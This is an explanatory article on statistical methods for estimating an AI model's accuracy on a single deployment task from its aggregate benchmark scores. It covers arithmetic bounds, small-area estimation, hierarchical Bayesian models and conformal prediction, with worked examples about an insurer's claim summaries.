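# Estimating how reliable an AI model will be on one task from its overall evaluation scores

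## What an overall score says about a single task

Companies that release AI models usually publish the models' scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. A benchmark score averages a model's results over hundreds or thousands of questions, often on many subjects. A firm that plans to use the model for one kind of work, say summarising insurance claims, needs to know how often the model will get that work right. Researchers have tried to estimate this rate from published scores with methods from survey statistics, educational testing and machine learning. All of these methods assume something about how the firm's work resembles the work in the tests, because averaging discards the differences between tasks.

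Success rates can differ widely between kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers the company's own use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. In October, the agents finished an estimated 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention. The estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

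The 79% for monitoring and the 25% for serving code may not be components of the 46%. The 46% covers October and a single band of task length, while the two category figures run from 1 August to 18 October, and EconoTimes gives no length band for them. For assignments of four to eight hours, the October figure was 35%. Still, a team that used 46% as its forecast would have been 33 points too low for monitoring and 21 points too high for serving code.

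An overall rate also changes when the mix of work changes. Suppose a team gives its agents only those two jobs, and they succeed at OpenAI's rates. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the assignments, the overall rate is 0.2 × 79 + 0.8 × 25, or about 36%. If monitoring grows to three fifths, the overall rate rises to about 57%, even though the agents have not improved. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where the figure for two-to-four-hour assignments had doubled from 23% in March. The mix of assignments changed over those months. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) noted that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

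### Items, tasks and labels

An *item* is one question or test case used to grade a model. A *task* is a kind of work with its own distribution of items, and the *target task* is the one the deployer cares about, with inputs as they occur in the deployer's use. A *label* is the graded outcome of the model on one item. In the simplest case, it is 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Task accuracy* is the share of items on which the model succeeds over the task's whole distribution, including untested items. An *aggregate score* is the model's average result over the items of many tasks.

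Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, put this in the language of survey sampling. They treat all the items of an evaluation as a finite population, which they divide into domains, their word for tasks. If a task has N items with labels y₁ to y_N, its accuracy is

A = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

and the aggregate score over m tasks is a weighted average of such accuracies:

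S = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_mA_m

where the weights add up to 1. If the publisher averages over items, a task's weight is its share of the items. If the publisher averages the task scores instead, a task with 50 items counts for as much as one with 5,000.

Accuracy also depends on what counts as one item. If a model gets 98% of simple additions right and its errors are independent, its accuracy drops to about 82% when ten additions are grouped into one exercise that counts as correct only if all ten are, though the arithmetic is no harder. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) call this amalgamation and regard it as a recurrent trick for making benchmarks more difficult. Multiple-choice questions raise accuracy, because the model can guess.

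A success rate also depends on how success is defined and judged. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report under the same main title, used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of researchers' sessions with agents. Its success rates left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which can matter a good deal. If a classifier cannot judge the outcome of a fifth of the sessions and finds 46% success among the rest, the rate over all sessions could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The September report also counted human interventions and found at least one in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the preceding six months. "Succeeded" and "succeeded unaided" are therefore different labels for the same work, with different accuracies. The November figures are for unaided success and come from an updated method.

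### Three senses of reliability

Suppose a model summarises 80% of an insurer's claims correctly. This is its task accuracy, which is what people planning staffing or costs usually mean by "reliability". About 800 of its next thousand claim summaries will be right.

A claims handler with one file open needs to know how likely the model is to get that particular claim right. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025 that averaged 79.8% on AIME, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. They point out that nobody can make an informed estimate for a single problem from that average alone, even when one problem is known to be very easy and another very hard. They add that the average extrapolates poorly even to other mathematics benchmarks. A forecast of 80% for every claim may be correct on average, but it doesn't help anyone decide which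 summaries a person should check.

Reliability can also mean succeeding on all k repeated runs, which matters when a system does the same job every night. Let p be the model's chance of success on a given item. Task accuracy is the average of p over the items, and if the runs are independent, the chance of succeeding on all k runs is the average of p^k. If p is 0.8 on every item, the model succeeds on all five of five runs for 0.8⁵, or 33%, of items. If the model instead always succeeds on four fifths of the items and always fails on the rest, that figure is 80%. Any other distribution of p with the same task accuracy gives a figure between these two, and one run per item is not enough to distinguish them.

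### How far a total constrains its parts

Some conclusions about a task follow from an overall score by arithmetic alone. Let the target task make up a share w of a test, let A be the model's accuracy on it, and let B be the model's accuracy on everything else. The overall score is

S = wA + (1 − w)B, so A = (S − (1 − w)B) / w.

All that is certain about B is that it lies between 0 and 1. A is at its lowest when the model gets the rest of the test entirely right (B = 1) and at its highest when the model gets the rest entirely wrong (B = 0). Since A itself must also lie between 0 and 1,

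max(0, (S − (1 − w))/w) ≤ A ≤ min(1, S/w).

The lower limit is easier to see in terms of failures. A model with S = 0.80 fails on 20% of the test. If the target task is 10% of the test, those failures could cover all of the task or none of it, so accuracy on the task could be anywhere from 0 to 1. At S = 0.95, the failures could cover at most half the task, so accuracy on it is at least 0.5. For each score and share below, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit is shown.

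| Task's share of the test | S = 0.80 | S = 0.95 | S = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An overall score guarantees a success rate above zero on a single task only when the test's overall failure rate is smaller than that task's share of the test. If the task is not in the test, even an overall score of 0.99 guarantees nothing about it. Most deployers are in this position because their own claims or contracts appear in no public benchmark.

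The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published this reasoning in 1953, for a problem with population statistics. Official tables might give the share of a district's residents who belonged to some group and the share who could read, but not how many members of the group could read. Social scientists call trying to recover the missing figure ecological inference. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) credits Duncan and Davis with limits that need no assumptions, and extends them from yes-or-no outcomes to quantities anywhere between 0 and 1. The algebra above also allows such quantities, so it covers graders who give partial credit. Its limits are also sharp, meaning that each value between them matches some possible set of results, so only further information can narrow them.

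Even overall scores from many tests can leave a wide range of possible accuracies on a single task. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on every test in a long series, and the target task's share of the test varies evenly from nothing to everything. The model's average accuracy on the task could still differ from 0.80, because it might do better or worse on the task depending on what else is in the test. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) analyzes this case for voting precincts instead of tests. When every overall score equals T, the Duncan–Davis limits on the average are T² and 2T − T², or 0.64 and 0.96 for T = 0.80. The paper's regression method narrows this range to about 0.73 to 0.87 by adding assumptions about how a group's behaviour changes with its share of the precinct, but in small samples its interval can miss the true value.

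A deployer can also narrow the limits with outside knowledge. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) derives sharp intervals from assumptions about the direction of a difference between groups, not its size. For a test, a deployer could similarly assume that the target task is no harder for the model than the rest. Then A cannot be below S, so a score of 0.80 puts A between 0.80 and 1. The overall score can't confirm that assumption. Approximate knowledge of the other tasks helps surprisingly little. Suppose S = 0.80, w = 0.1, and the insurer knows that accuracy on the rest of the test is between 0.75 and 0.85. Accuracy on the target task could still be anywhere from 0.35 to 1, because dividing by a small w magnifies any uncertainty about the rest.

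A model's scores on the parts of an evaluation tend to be much closer to its overall score than the worst case allows, but not close enough for the overall score to replace them. When OpenAI tested how safely some older models responded to difficult harmful requests, o1 and o3 both scored 0.92 overall. On requests for self-harm instructions, o3 scored 1 and o1 only 0.85. On threatening hate speech, o3 scored 0.82 and o1 scored 0.91. The results cover seven categories, and the overall scores are roughly consistent with weighting them equally. With equal weights, a model that scored 0.92 overall could have scored as low as 0.44 in one category, but the lowest category score for either model was 0.82. Much of the research on predicting task accuracy is an attempt to measure how close part scores typically are to the overall score and use that to make predictions.

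### Sampling error, bias and variance

The limits above treat scores as exact. In practice a score on a narrow task often rests on few items, and a different handful would have given a different result. If n items come at random from a task with accuracy A, the share of successes among them is a *direct estimate* of A: it uses labels from that task and nothing else. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

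√(A(1 − A)/n).

In the same OpenAI tests, o4-mini had a comparatively low score for refusing to produce extremist propaganda, and OpenAI noted that the category had only 30 prompts, of which the model handled 28 correctly. That is 93%, with a standard error of about 4.6 points. The usual rough 95% interval, two standard errors either side, runs from 84% to an impossible 102%. The Wilson interval, a standard remedy for small samples, runs from 79% to 98%. One more correct refusal would have raised the score by over three points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many labels, so budget soon limits the number of local tests.

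An aggregate score has hardly any such error. With 10,000 items and a score of 80%, the standard error is 0.4 points. But this is precision about the average of the whole test. As an estimate of one task within it, the total may be 20 or 40 points off, and another 10,000 items of the same mixture would leave it just as far off. Statisticians call a persistent error of this kind *bias*, and the scatter from one sample to the next *variance*. The two combine as

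mean squared error = bias² + variance.

A direct estimate from a random sample is unbiased, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 20 labels and a true accuracy of 80%, its typical error is about 9 points. An estimate that averages 5 points too high, with a standard deviation of 2 points, has a typical error of only 5.4 points, so it is better for most purposes. Shrinkage deliberately accepts some bias to reduce variance by pulling a noisy direct estimate towards the value predicted from the other tasks. Kawano and colleagues stress that such an estimate must be judged by its total error, because low variance alone doesn't show that it is close to the truth.

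Whether the estimates are unbiased depends on how the labeled examples were chosen. Kawano and colleagues showed this with PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated every response from a language model, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then computed estimates as if the samples were random. The estimates were biased, and the bias persisted as the sample grew. The 95% intervals contained the true average well under 95% of the time. An insurer that grades only the summaries customers complained about has the same problem, and grading more of them would make it more confident in a wrong estimate.

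### New tasks, new models and new conditions

Predictions from existing scores extend them to a new task, a new model or new conditions. The *task* is new when a model has results on many benchmarks but nobody has tried it on, for example, insurance claims. The *model* is new when an insurer has graded three earlier models on its claims and wants to know about one that came out last week. The *conditions* are new when the model and the nominal task stay the same but the inputs, tools, instructions or users change. Evidence that a method works in one of these cases is not evidence that it works in the others. For example, a method that ranks new models well on old questions may be no help in predicting performance on a new kind of question.

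It is easy to overlook a change in conditions when the task keeps the same name. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that their research organisation, Epoch AI, does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as the staff do. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the points on the grading rubric. That figure includes partial credit, so it does not mean that 65% of the jobs were good enough to use. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work: benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, designers often calibrate them against earlier AI systems rather than people, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

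### What a deployer may have in hand

How much anyone can say about the target task depends on the information available. For the insurer there are five common situations.

| What the insurer has | What it can learn from it | What it must assume to reach its own claims |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | The arithmetic limits, if claims like its own are in the test | That its task is close to the average one |
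| A scorecard of many benchmarks | How much the model's accuracy varies between tasks, and which scores move together | That its task behaves like those on the scorecard |
| Item-by-item records for this or earlier models | Which questions are hard, and for which models | That the pattern of difficulty holds for its claims and for the new model |
| Ungraded claims from its own files | What the inputs look like: their length, subject and apparent difficulty | That the features that went with success elsewhere do so here |
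| Some graded summaries of its own claims | A direct estimate with a standard error | That it chose the claims at random and that conditions will stay the same |

Each line of research requires the data in a different row of this table. Studies that predict one benchmark from others need a scorecard. Item response theory, which explains each result by a model's ability and an item's difficulty, needs item-by-item records. Assessors, separate predictors of whether a given model will succeed on a given item, can work with ungraded inputs once trained on graded results from elsewhere. Small-area estimation, a family of survey methods for many small groups, combines a few local labels with results from other tasks. Even a method with strong results is of no use to an insurer that lacks the data it requires. The fourth row is often the easiest to move into because the claims are already on file,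 while the fifth takes an expert's time for every summary.

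## Theory: how many local tests the scores on other tasks are worth

Suppose the insurer has graded 15 of its own claim summaries and also has the model's scores on 20 other tasks. The grades give a noisy estimate of how reliable the model is on claim summaries, and the scores come from different tasks. Small-area estimation gives a rule for weighting the two, which the insurer can use to work out how many graded summaries the other scores are worth.

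### From small towns to tasks

The US Census Bureau had a similar problem estimating incomes after the 1970 census. In places with fewer than 1,000 residents, the sample gave a noisy average, while the average for the surrounding county didn't reflect real differences between places. In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published estimates that combined each place's own sample with a prediction from a regression. The combined estimates had smaller errors on average than either the samples or the county figures.

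*Guidelines to Small Area Estimation for Poverty Mapping* (Corral, Molina and colleagues, 2022), a World Bank manual, calls Fay and Herriot's model the most popular one for data with one figure per area. The Census Bureau regularly uses the model to estimate poverty in counties and states, and the Department of Education uses those estimates to divide federal money among school districts.

Fay and Herriot adapted a surprising result from Stein (1956), *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, about estimating several unknown means from one noisy, normally distributed measurement of each. The obvious estimate of each mean is its own measurement. Stein proved that when there are three or more means, some other method has a smaller total squared error on average, whatever the true means are. Brown (2008), in *Charles Stein's 1956 inadmissibility paper*, recalled that many people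 at first took this for a mathematical peculiarity.

In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula. Let X₁ to X_p be the measurements, each expressed as a distance from some value fixed in advance and scaled so that its sampling variance is 1. The formula multiplies every measurement by the same factor:

1 − (p − 2)/(X₁² + … + X_p²).

With ten means, the obvious method has an expected total squared error of 10. If all ten true means equal the value fixed in advance, the James–Stein error is only 2. It rises towards 10 as the true means move away from that value, but always stays below 10. This holds even if the means are unrelated.

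The guarantee is for the total error, so the error for an individual mean can get worse. A publisher estimating accuracy on fifty tasks might accept that, but the insurer cares about one task, so it needs some reason to think that task is like the others.

### The two-level model

Fay and Herriot's model supplies such a reason in the form of an assumption. For each task, it has two equations:

y = A + e

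A = p + u

In the first, y is the direct estimate, A is the true accuracy, and e is the sampling error, with variance v. In the second, p is a prediction from a regression on features of the task, such as its subject or the length of its documents. The *task effect* u is the part of the true accuracy that the features don't explain. It averages zero over tasks and has variance τ². Without features, p is the mean accuracy over tasks, m, and τ is the *between-task spread*, the standard deviation of the model's true accuracy across tasks.

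The combined estimate is a weighted average, wy + (1 − w)p. Its error is we − (1 − w)u. Since the sampling error and the task effect are uncorrelated, the mean squared error is

w²v + (1 − w)²τ².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wv = (1 − w)τ², so the best weight on the local data is

w = τ²/(τ² + v).

If tasks differ a lot, τ² is large and the local result gets most of the weight. If the local sample is small, v is large and the estimate moves towards the prediction, which is called shrinkage. At the best weight, the mean squared error is τ²v/(τ² + v), which is smaller than either τ² or v.

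With no local labels, w is zero and the estimate is just the prediction. Corral and colleagues count this as an advantage of the model, because it gives estimates for areas the survey did not cover. The typical error is then τ, plus a little for uncertainty in the prediction. With twenty perfectly measured tasks, τ = 10 points and no features, the error is about 10.2 points. Adding more items to those twenty tasks would not reduce it.

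### The exchange rate

The sampling variance of a single label from a task with accuracy A is A(1 − A). To average this over tasks, note that A averages m and A² averages m² + τ². The average variance of one label is therefore m(1 − m) − τ², and n labels have an average variance of

(m(1 − m) − τ²)/n.

The mean of the other tasks, used alone, has variance τ² around the target's accuracy. The two are equally good when n equals

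n₀ = (m(1 − m) − τ²)/τ².

The number of local labels that the other tasks are worth, n₀, is the ratio of the variance within tasks to the variance between them. With n local labels, the weight on the local data is n/(n + n₀), so local data should count for more than half only once the insurer has more than n₀ labels.

The table gives n₀ for a mean accuracy of 80% and the typical errors, in percentage points, for an insurer with 15 labels. The figures hold if the insurer's task comes from the same population as the scored tasks and if m and τ are known.

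| Between-task spread τ | n₀ | Error, other tasks only | Error, 15 labels only | Error, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 20 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| 10 points | 15 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 5 points | 63 | 5 | 10.2 | 4.5 |

In the middle row, the scorecard and the 15 local labels each have a typical error of 10 points, and combining them reduces it to about 7. The scorecard hardly helps in the top row, and the local labels hardly help in the bottom row because the other tasks already predict this one to within about 5 points.

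The same calculation can be done in Bayesian form. The insurer starts with a *prior*, a distribution for the unknown accuracy before it sees any local labels. The usual choice for a success rate is the Beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, work like counts of earlier successes and failures. Its mean is m = a/(a + b), and its variance is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Setting the variance equal to τ² gives a + b = m(1 − m)/τ² − 1, which is the same as n₀.

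For m = 0.80 and τ = 10 points, the prior is Beta(12, 3), equivalent to 15 earlier summaries of which 12 were right. If 9 of the insurer's own 15 summaries are right, the direct estimate is 60% and the combined estimate is (12 + 9)/(15 + 15), or 70%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends this family of priors for grading language models, in a version that also handles partial credit. It allows evaluators to include earlier evidence in the prior "when justified".

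A Beta distribution may have the wrong shape. If the model gets 95% on half the tasks and 65% on the other half, no task is near the mean of 80%, and pulling every estimate towards 80% wastes information. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) instead models repeated tests of one system with a mixture of several Beta distributions. With five trials per task, its estimates closely followed a reference based on 80 trials.

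Good features raise n₀ because they leave less of the variance between tasks unexplained. If they explain three quarters of it, the unexplained spread falls from 10 points to 5, and n₀ rises from 15 to 63 for a task with a predicted accuracy of 80%. But useful features can be hard to find. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) applied the same weighted estimator to some small language models and found that most task features were not very informative.

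### Estimating the spread

Everything above depends on τ, which nobody observes directly. Scores on a scorecard vary more than the true accuracies do, because each score also contains sampling error. The extra variance has to come off:

τ² ≈ variance of the scores − average sampling variance.

For a task with score y on n items, an unbiased estimate of the sampling variance is y(1 − y)/(n − 1). Suppose twenty tasks with ten items each have an average score of 80% and a standard deviation of 15.8 points, which is a variance of 0.025. If the average sampling variance is 0.015, subtracting it leaves a τ² of 0.010, so τ is 10 points and the other tasks are worth 15 labels. Without the subtraction, the estimate of τ would be 15.8 points, and the other tasks would seem to be worth only 5 labels.

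The subtraction can also give a negative number, especially with few items per task. Fogliato and colleagues follow the usual practice of replacing it with zero. But a spread of zero means that tasks differ only in ways the features predict, so local data gets no weight, however many labels the insurer collects.

Even exact scores leave τ uncertain when there are few tasks. If ten tasks have a mean accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and accuracies are roughly normal, a 95% interval for τ runs from about 7 to 18 points, so n₀ could be from about 4 to 33. Adding items to the ten tasks does not narrow this range.

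A single published total is not enough to estimate τ. A model that scores 80% overall might get 80% on every task, in which case τ is zero and n₀ is infinite. It might also get everything right on four fifths of the tasks and everything wrong on the rest, in which case τ is 40 points and n₀ is zero. The variance of the individual labels is 0.16 in both cases, so a breakdown by task is needed to work out how much of it lies between tasks.

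A model's accuracy probably varies less between the chapters of one examination than between an examination and office work, so a spread estimated from the chapters would lead the insurer to overvalue the scorecard.

### What the UK and US institutes recommend

Hierarchical models estimate m, τ and the individual accuracies together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends Bayesian models of this kind for AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points. These models share information between tasks through *partial pooling*, in which each task keeps its own estimate but results on the other tasks influence it. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) had already compared pairs of machine-learning classifiers this way, and reduced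 the estimation error by analysing all the data sets jointly.

In Luettgau and colleagues' first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had an estimated accuracy of 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. They had 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers, so an average over all the answers would be about 78%. Their statistical model instead puts overall performance halfway between the two domains. For predicting a new task, the average over tasks is the relevant m, because the number of questions in a benchmark doesn't affect how likely the insurer's work is to resemble it. At face value, the two domains have a spread of 26 points, which would make their average worth about two local labels, but two domains are far too few to estimate a spread.

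With so few tasks, the estimate of τ depends heavily on its prior. In that example, the prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. Near an accuracy of 80%, 0.2 corresponds to about 3 percentage points, and a spread that small makes the other tasks worth more than 150 labels. The example had thousands of answers per domain, so the prior did little harm and the estimates stayed close to the raw averages. If an insurer with 15 labels and a few benchmark scores used the same prior, the estimate for its own task could be pulled strongly towards the scores on the others. Luettgau and colleagues advise checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, then checking the fit and comparing alternative models.

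For agents, they recommend a beta-binomial model, in which each problem has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. They ran several AI models, mostly from early 2025, ten times on each of the 165 problems in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. On most problems the AI models either succeeded every time or failed every time, and the beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a model without that variation between problems. For the insurer, ten runs on one claim may therefore give little more information about the task than one run, so the n in the weight n/(n + n₀) should count separate claims rather than runs.

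In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for AI evaluation. *New Report*, NIST's summary of it, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider uncertainty intervals, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

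NIST estimated generalized accuracy with mixed models, which are regressions that include random effects much like the task effect u. On 22 language models and three benchmarks, the estimates were close to simple averages and had narrower intervals, but they required more assumptions about the data. NIST therefore asks evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions.

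The mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. They were more consistent from run to run on any one table problem, but their accuracy varied more from one table problem to another. Generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, so the insurer also needs the between-task spread to estimate reliability on a new task.

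### When the target task is unlike the others

The typical errors in the table are averages over all the tasks that the target might have been, but the insurer has only one task. With m = 0.80, n₀ = 15 and 15 local labels, the combined estimate gives equal weight to the local labels and the scores on other tasks. It has a smaller typical error than the direct estimate when the true accuracy is between 58% and 92%, and a larger one outside that range. If the true accuracy is 50%, the combined estimate will average 65%, and its typical error will be about 16 points, compared with 13 for the 15 labels alone.

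More generally, benchmarks may be easier than the deployer's kind of work. Suppose that tasks like the insurer's average 70% instead of 80%, with the same spread of 10 points. The benchmark average alone is then off by about 14 points instead of 10. Combining it with 15 labels at equal weights gives an error of about 9 points, compared with 11.5 for the labels alone. If tasks like the insurer's average only 60%, combining the two no longer helps. A moderate mismatch therefore increases the error much more for an insurer with no labels than for one with 15.

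The local labels also give a rough check on the mismatch. Under the Beta(12, 3) prior, the insurer should expect about 12 successes in 15 and would see seven or fewer only about 3% of the time. If it gets seven, it has good reason to doubt that its task belongs with the others and should give their scores less weight or drop them. Ten successes would be unremarkable but would not rule out a mismatch.

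Very small samples cause a different problem for Fay and Herriot's method, which, as Corral and colleagues point out, treats the sampling variances as known although in practice they are estimates. If everyone in a small sample is poor, or no one is, the estimated variance is zero. Similarly, an insurer that gets five correct summaries out of five would give its local data a weight of 1 and estimate reliability at 100%. The Beta prior avoids this. Beta(12, 3) with five successes gives an estimate of 17/20, or 85%.

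### Intervals that are too narrow

*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) uses a simulation of school tests to show how badly the intervals from a hierarchical model can fail. The main US national assessment does not publish a state's average for any group with fewer than 62 sampled students. Yavuz and Kaplan built an artificial population of students from public statistics, so that they knew the true averages. They drew 100 samples from ten states that resembled the rest of the country and 100 from ten that did not, then estimated averages for the small groups with a standard hierarchical model and with a more flexible one.

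The standard model's 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time in the similar states and 50% of the time in the dissimilar ones. The flexible model's intervals contained it 93% of the time in both groups of states. Asian students in Alaska, who numbered about 26 in a typical sample, were an extreme case. The standard model's interval contained their true average 2% of the time.

The cause was that the standard model gave each state its own general level but assumed that the differences between groups of students were the same in every state, so a group within a state had no effect of its own. In the notation above, this sets τ to zero for the groups whose averages the model was supposed to estimate. The flexible model let the differences between groups vary by state.

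On average, though, the standard model's estimates were closer to the truth. They were off by 5.2 points in the similar states and 7.5 in the dissimilar ones, while the flexible model's were off by almost 11 in both. Much of this advantage came from groups with three or fewer sampled students. The simulation had set their true averages near the national average for each group, so heavy shrinkage was bound to do well. Among groups of more than 30 students in the dissimilar states, the flexible model was more accurate, with an error of 5.2 points compared with 6.4. A method can therefore have a low average error and still give unreliable intervals.

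Yavuz and Kaplan found the same fault in real results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, for native and immigrant students in 78 countries. The gap between native and first-generation immigrant students ranged from 91 points in favour of natives to 96 points in favour of immigrants, but the standard model assumed the same gap in every country. Its 95% intervals averaged about six points wide, both for groups of 30 students or fewer and for groups of more than 500. For the small groups, intervals based on their own data averaged 109 points. When Yavuz and Kaplan let the gaps vary by country, the standard model gave nearly the same results as their own method. They warn that the choice of prior would matter more with fewer areas.

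An insurer could make this mistake by pooling the scores of several AI models and assuming that long documents lower every model's score by the same number of points. With enough data, it would estimate the average drop precisely, but its interval for the one model it plans to use would be too narrow. A warning sign is that the interval stays the same width no matter how few local labels the insurer uses.

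The insurer can test its 95% intervals by leaving out each scored task in turn, predicting its result from the other tasks, and counting how often the interval contains the actual result, after allowing for sampling error in that result. If the true coverage is only 72% and the tasks are independent, the chance that at least 18 of 20 intervals contain the result is about 5%, so 20 tasks would usually reveal the problem. With ten tasks, the chance of at least nine successes is about 18%. Passing the test shows that the intervals work for tasks like those on the scorecard, but the insurer needs its own labels to find out whether its claims are like those tasks.

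## Theory: what conformal prediction can guarantee about an untested task

Conformal prediction needs fewer assumptions than the hierarchical model whose intervals failed in Yavuz and Kaplan's simulation. It builds a range around any predictor's output, with a guaranteed hit rate if past and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A poor predictor makes the range wide but does not lower its hit rate. The guarantee depends on whether the insurer treats whole tasks or single claim summaries as the cases.

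### The method and its proof

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes several versions of the method. *Split* conformal prediction is the most used in practice. Suppose the insurer wants to predict the grade out of 100 that an expert would give the next claim summary.

1. Choose a predictor without using the cases in the next step. Here it is an AI judge that grades summaries.
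2. Take n cases with known outcomes, the *calibration set*, and work out how badly each outcome fits its prediction. The textbook calls this number a conformal score. To keep it apart from benchmark scores, call it the *misfit*. Here it is the distance between the judge's grade and the expert's.
3. Sort the misfits from smallest to largest and find the one in position k, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the error rate the insurer will tolerate.
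4. For a new case, predict every outcome whose misfit would be no larger than that one.

With 99 graded summaries and α = 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest misfit is 12 points and the judge scores a new summary at 70, the predicted range is 58 to 82.

The proof uses only the ranks of the misfits, so it doesn't depend on the shape of their distribution or the quality of the judge. If the 99 old summaries and the new one are exchangeable and no two misfits are equal, the new summary's still unknown misfit is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The range contains the expert's grade exactly when the new misfit is among the 90 smallest of the 100, which has a probability of 90/100. In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the probability.

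With too few cases, the guarantee still holds but is useless. For example, eight cases at 90% confidence give k = 9, but there are only eight misfits, so the range must include every possible grade.

### Whole tasks as the cases

For a task with no local labels, the insurer can use the scored tasks as the calibration set and doesn't need a predictor. If K scored tasks and the new one are exchangeable, each of the K + 1 is equally likely to have the lowest score. The model's score on the new task therefore has at most a 1/(K + 1) chance of falling below the lowest past score, which makes that past score a lower bound with that error rate. Confidence of 90% requires at least 9 scored tasks, 95% requires 19, and 99% requires 99.

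Suppose a model has these scores on 19 tasks, with 100 items in each:

62, 66, 69, 71, 73, 75, 76, 78, 79, 80, 81, 83, 84, 85, 87, 88, 90, 93, 96.

The average is about 80. With 95% confidence, the model would score at least 62, its lowest score so far, on a twentieth task. The second-lowest score, 66, is a 90% lower bound, and the fourth-lowest, 71, is an 80% lower bound. The range from 62 to 96 is a two-sided interval with 90% confidence.

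A conventional calculation that assumes normally distributed scores gives a 95% lower bound of about 64, so dropping the assumption lowers the bound by only two points in this example. At 99%, the normal calculation gives about 56, while the conformal method gives no bound with fewer than 99 tasks. The 56 comes from the assumed shape of the lower tail, where the insurer has no data.

A good predictor can raise the bound. If features of a task predict its score to within a few points, the insurer can subtract a typical shortfall from the prediction. The same steps can put an interval around a score predicted from other benchmarks. But fitting the predictor leaves fewer tasks for setting the bound. If nine of the 19 are used for fitting, the remaining ten support at most 10/11, or 91%, confidence.

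The bound of 62 applies to the score the model would get on 100 items from the new task, and its true accuracy could be lower. If its true accuracy were 61% or less, the model would score below 62 at least half the time. Since scores below 62 have a probability of at most 5%, an accuracy of 61% or less has a probability of at most 10%. The insurer can therefore be 90% confident that accuracy on its task is above 61%, if exchangeability holds.

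The 95% is an average over possible 19-task scorecards as well as possible new tasks. An unlucky scorecard might contain no hard tasks. If tasks are independent draws from one population, the chance is 0.9¹⁹, about one in seven, that more than a tenth of all tasks would score below the lowest of the 19. The insurer would need 59 tasks to be 95% confident that at least 95% of all tasks would score above the lowest score on the scorecard.

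The arithmetic is simple, but the assumption of exchangeability is much harder to satisfy. It means that if someone removed the names from the 20 tasks and shuffled them, there would be no reason to think the insurer's task was likely to be harder than the others. But benchmarks favour easily graded work, as Hong and colleagues noted, and the insurer didn't pick its task at random. Conformal prediction avoids the assumptions about the shape of the distribution that Fay and Herriot's intervals usually need, but it still needs the target task to resemble the scored ones.

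Choosing a model by its scorecard can also break exchangeability. If the insurer compares ten models and picks the one with the best scores, those scores are partly due to luck that won't carry over to the new task. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a similar case as an exercise, in which someone chooses between two predictors by their errors on the calibration data and so loses the guarantee. The insurer could avoid this by using some tasks to choose the model and others to compute the bound.

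### Many items in few tasks

Scorecards often include several scores from the same benchmark. If the 19 scores came from four benchmarks, the insurer's work would be more like a fifth benchmark than a twentieth subject, so counting all 19 separately would overstate the evidence.

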